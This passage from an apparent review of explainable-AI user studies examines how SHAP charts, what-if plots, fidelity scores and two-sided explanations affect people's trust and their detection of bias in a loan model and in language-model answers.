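| SHAP, one bar per feature | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
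| SHAP, a single divided bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| Coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| What-if plots | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| If-then rules with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better trusted it less, with a correlation of −0.28. In a statistical analysis, perceived bias accounted for this. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, for a combined loss of about 0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension. Comprehension had no significant effect of its own after controlling for perceived bias.

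The model did discriminate, so lower trust was the right response. Kaufman and colleagues then used new groups of participants to test whether comprehension affects perceived bias and whether perceived bias affects trust. When they added exact values to the what-if plots, comprehension rose, perceived bias rose and trust fell. When they replaced the model with one that approved men and women at similar rates, perceived bias fell and trust rose. They tested the replacement model only with a chart designed to be easy to understand, so the experiment doesn't show whether better comprehension would increase trust in a fair model.

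Some participants thought that even the fair model discriminated, just because its inputs included sex and age, so perceiving bias doesn't necessarily mean detecting it. People also trusted the model about 1.3 standard deviations more when they expected it to give them a loan, or agreed that it shouldn't, while the exact values lowered trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

In a third experiment, the most worrying for designers, one group saw a simplified chart and another saw a more complicated one that showed a what-if plot when users hovered over a feature. Both charts explained the same model, and comprehension was almost the same, but the second group perceived less bias and trusted the model more. The effects were small, at 0.27 and 0.20 standard deviations. The charts also differed in other ways, including whether they had axes, so the what-if plots may not have been the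 cause.

### Showing people a score

One possible remedy is to tell users how faithful the explanation is. RuleMatrix does this with a fidelity badge. People could read the badge, but a low score might not make them less confident.

The strongest evidence that people act on such scores comes from *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), which tested a different kind of explanation. Participants judged whether an AI model had correctly answered a question about a picture they couldn't see. They read the model's written explanation, and some also saw a quality score. Other AI models had calculated this score from how well the picture supported the explanation and how well the explanation ruled out other answers.

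On one set of questions, the score made people's judgements 11.1 percentage points more accurate and reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by 15.4 points. These figures exclude "unsure" answers. Real scores worked better than random ones, and scores that tracked the model's accuracy more closely generally helped more.

The researchers also showed people the same numbers under different names, and the names made almost no difference. People apparently used the number as a clue to whether the answer was right, regardless of its name. That worked because these scores did predict right answers, but a surrogate's fidelity need not. If an officer reads "98% fidelity" as "98% likely to be the right decision", an accurate score will create false confidence.

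*FINCH* (2025), which describes a tool that displays the uncertainty of its explanations, offers slight evidence of this confusion. All the participants were very experienced in machine learning, but one at first mistook the display for the uncertainty of the model's prediction. They all eventually understood it, but a loan officer using such a tool may not have anyone to ask.

None of these experiments showed people both a high-fidelity and a low-fidelity surrogate and measured whether their confidence followed the fidelity score. Even if confidence did follow the score, that would not have kept the law students from being misled, because their most misleading surrogate scored 98.2%.

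### Showing people a disagreement

An interface can show two conflicting explanations instead of a score. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) asked people to identify fake reviews and showed them one explanation for the model's prediction and another for the opposite prediction. This reduced overreliance on the model without lowering accuracy.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar experiment with answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Their participants had finished secondary school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each group had about 25 people.

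| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |

The middle column is derived from the paper's other figures. One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Only two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but the reduction was about six answers in a hundred, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. People shown the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements as those shown two-sided arguments, so the abstract's claim that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones is too strong.

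Showing disagreement can also backfire. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared combined advice from an AI system with separate advice based on each type of input. People given separate advice overrode the system measurably less often when it was wrong. Explanations had no significant effect on this. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them.

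In all three studies, the conflict was about the answer. Conflicts about the reasons for an answer are harder to use because they have many harmless causes. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that the explanation of a single credit refusal varied substantially between runs of the software, although the model and its prediction stayed the same. A credit officer who saw two of these explanations would know not to rely on either, but couldn't tell which was more accurate.

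*XALIGN* (2026) describes an interface that shows where LIME and two versions of SHAP disagree, and it treats agreement as a sign that an explanation is robust. Disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but agreement, particularly between two versions of SHAP, is weaker evidence of robustness because methods that share an assumption can share the resulting error.

### Catching the error by running the model

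Most people in these experiments could only look at an explanation. Someone who can run the real model can test the explanation much better. In the example about age and jobs, the officer could change a refused applicant's age from 29 to 31. The surrogate would still predict a refusal, but the model would approve the loan.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) show in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* that readers can misjudge which sentences in a language model's written reasoning affect later ones. They removed single sentences from the reasoning and reran the model to see whether a later sentence changed. They then asked 80 people with degrees to pick, from four sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

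The test was harsh. In the paper's example, the correct choice is a filler remark about going step by step, and removing it could have changed the order of the reasoning without affecting the answer. Still, a few reruns were enough to answer a question that could not be answered by careful reading.

It is much less certain that users would run such tests. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore explanations of the bail model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one was willing to trust the model. If the students had trusted it at the 70% rate found in the main study, the chance of one or none doing so would have been only about 1%.

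That is encouraging, but the students were exploring more surrogates, not running the model. Rules sorted by race mention race whether or not the model depends on it, and these students had already objected to race as an input, so they might have rejected a fair model for the same reason.

The results for the what-if plots in the study by Kaufman and colleagues suggest the opposite. One plot showed how the prediction would change if the applicant's sex were different, which is the test that an officer worried about discrimination should run. Yet of the six groups, the people with these plots perceived the least bias. They had to work out for themselves what the plots meant.

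An unfaithful explanation also affects which tests people think of. An officer who reads that years in the job matter may try that slider and find that it does nothing, which would be a useful warning. But the officer may not think to try age, because the chart gives no reason to. The law students would have known to test race because they already cared about it, while the data scientists who took charts at face value had less reason to be suspicious.

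Even if the officer suspects nothing, the interface could list the 20 past applicants on whom the surrogate and the model disagree. The model refused the ten who are under 30 with at least five years in the job, and approved the ten who are 30 or over and newer to their jobs. An officer who saw that list would probably think of age as a possible factor.
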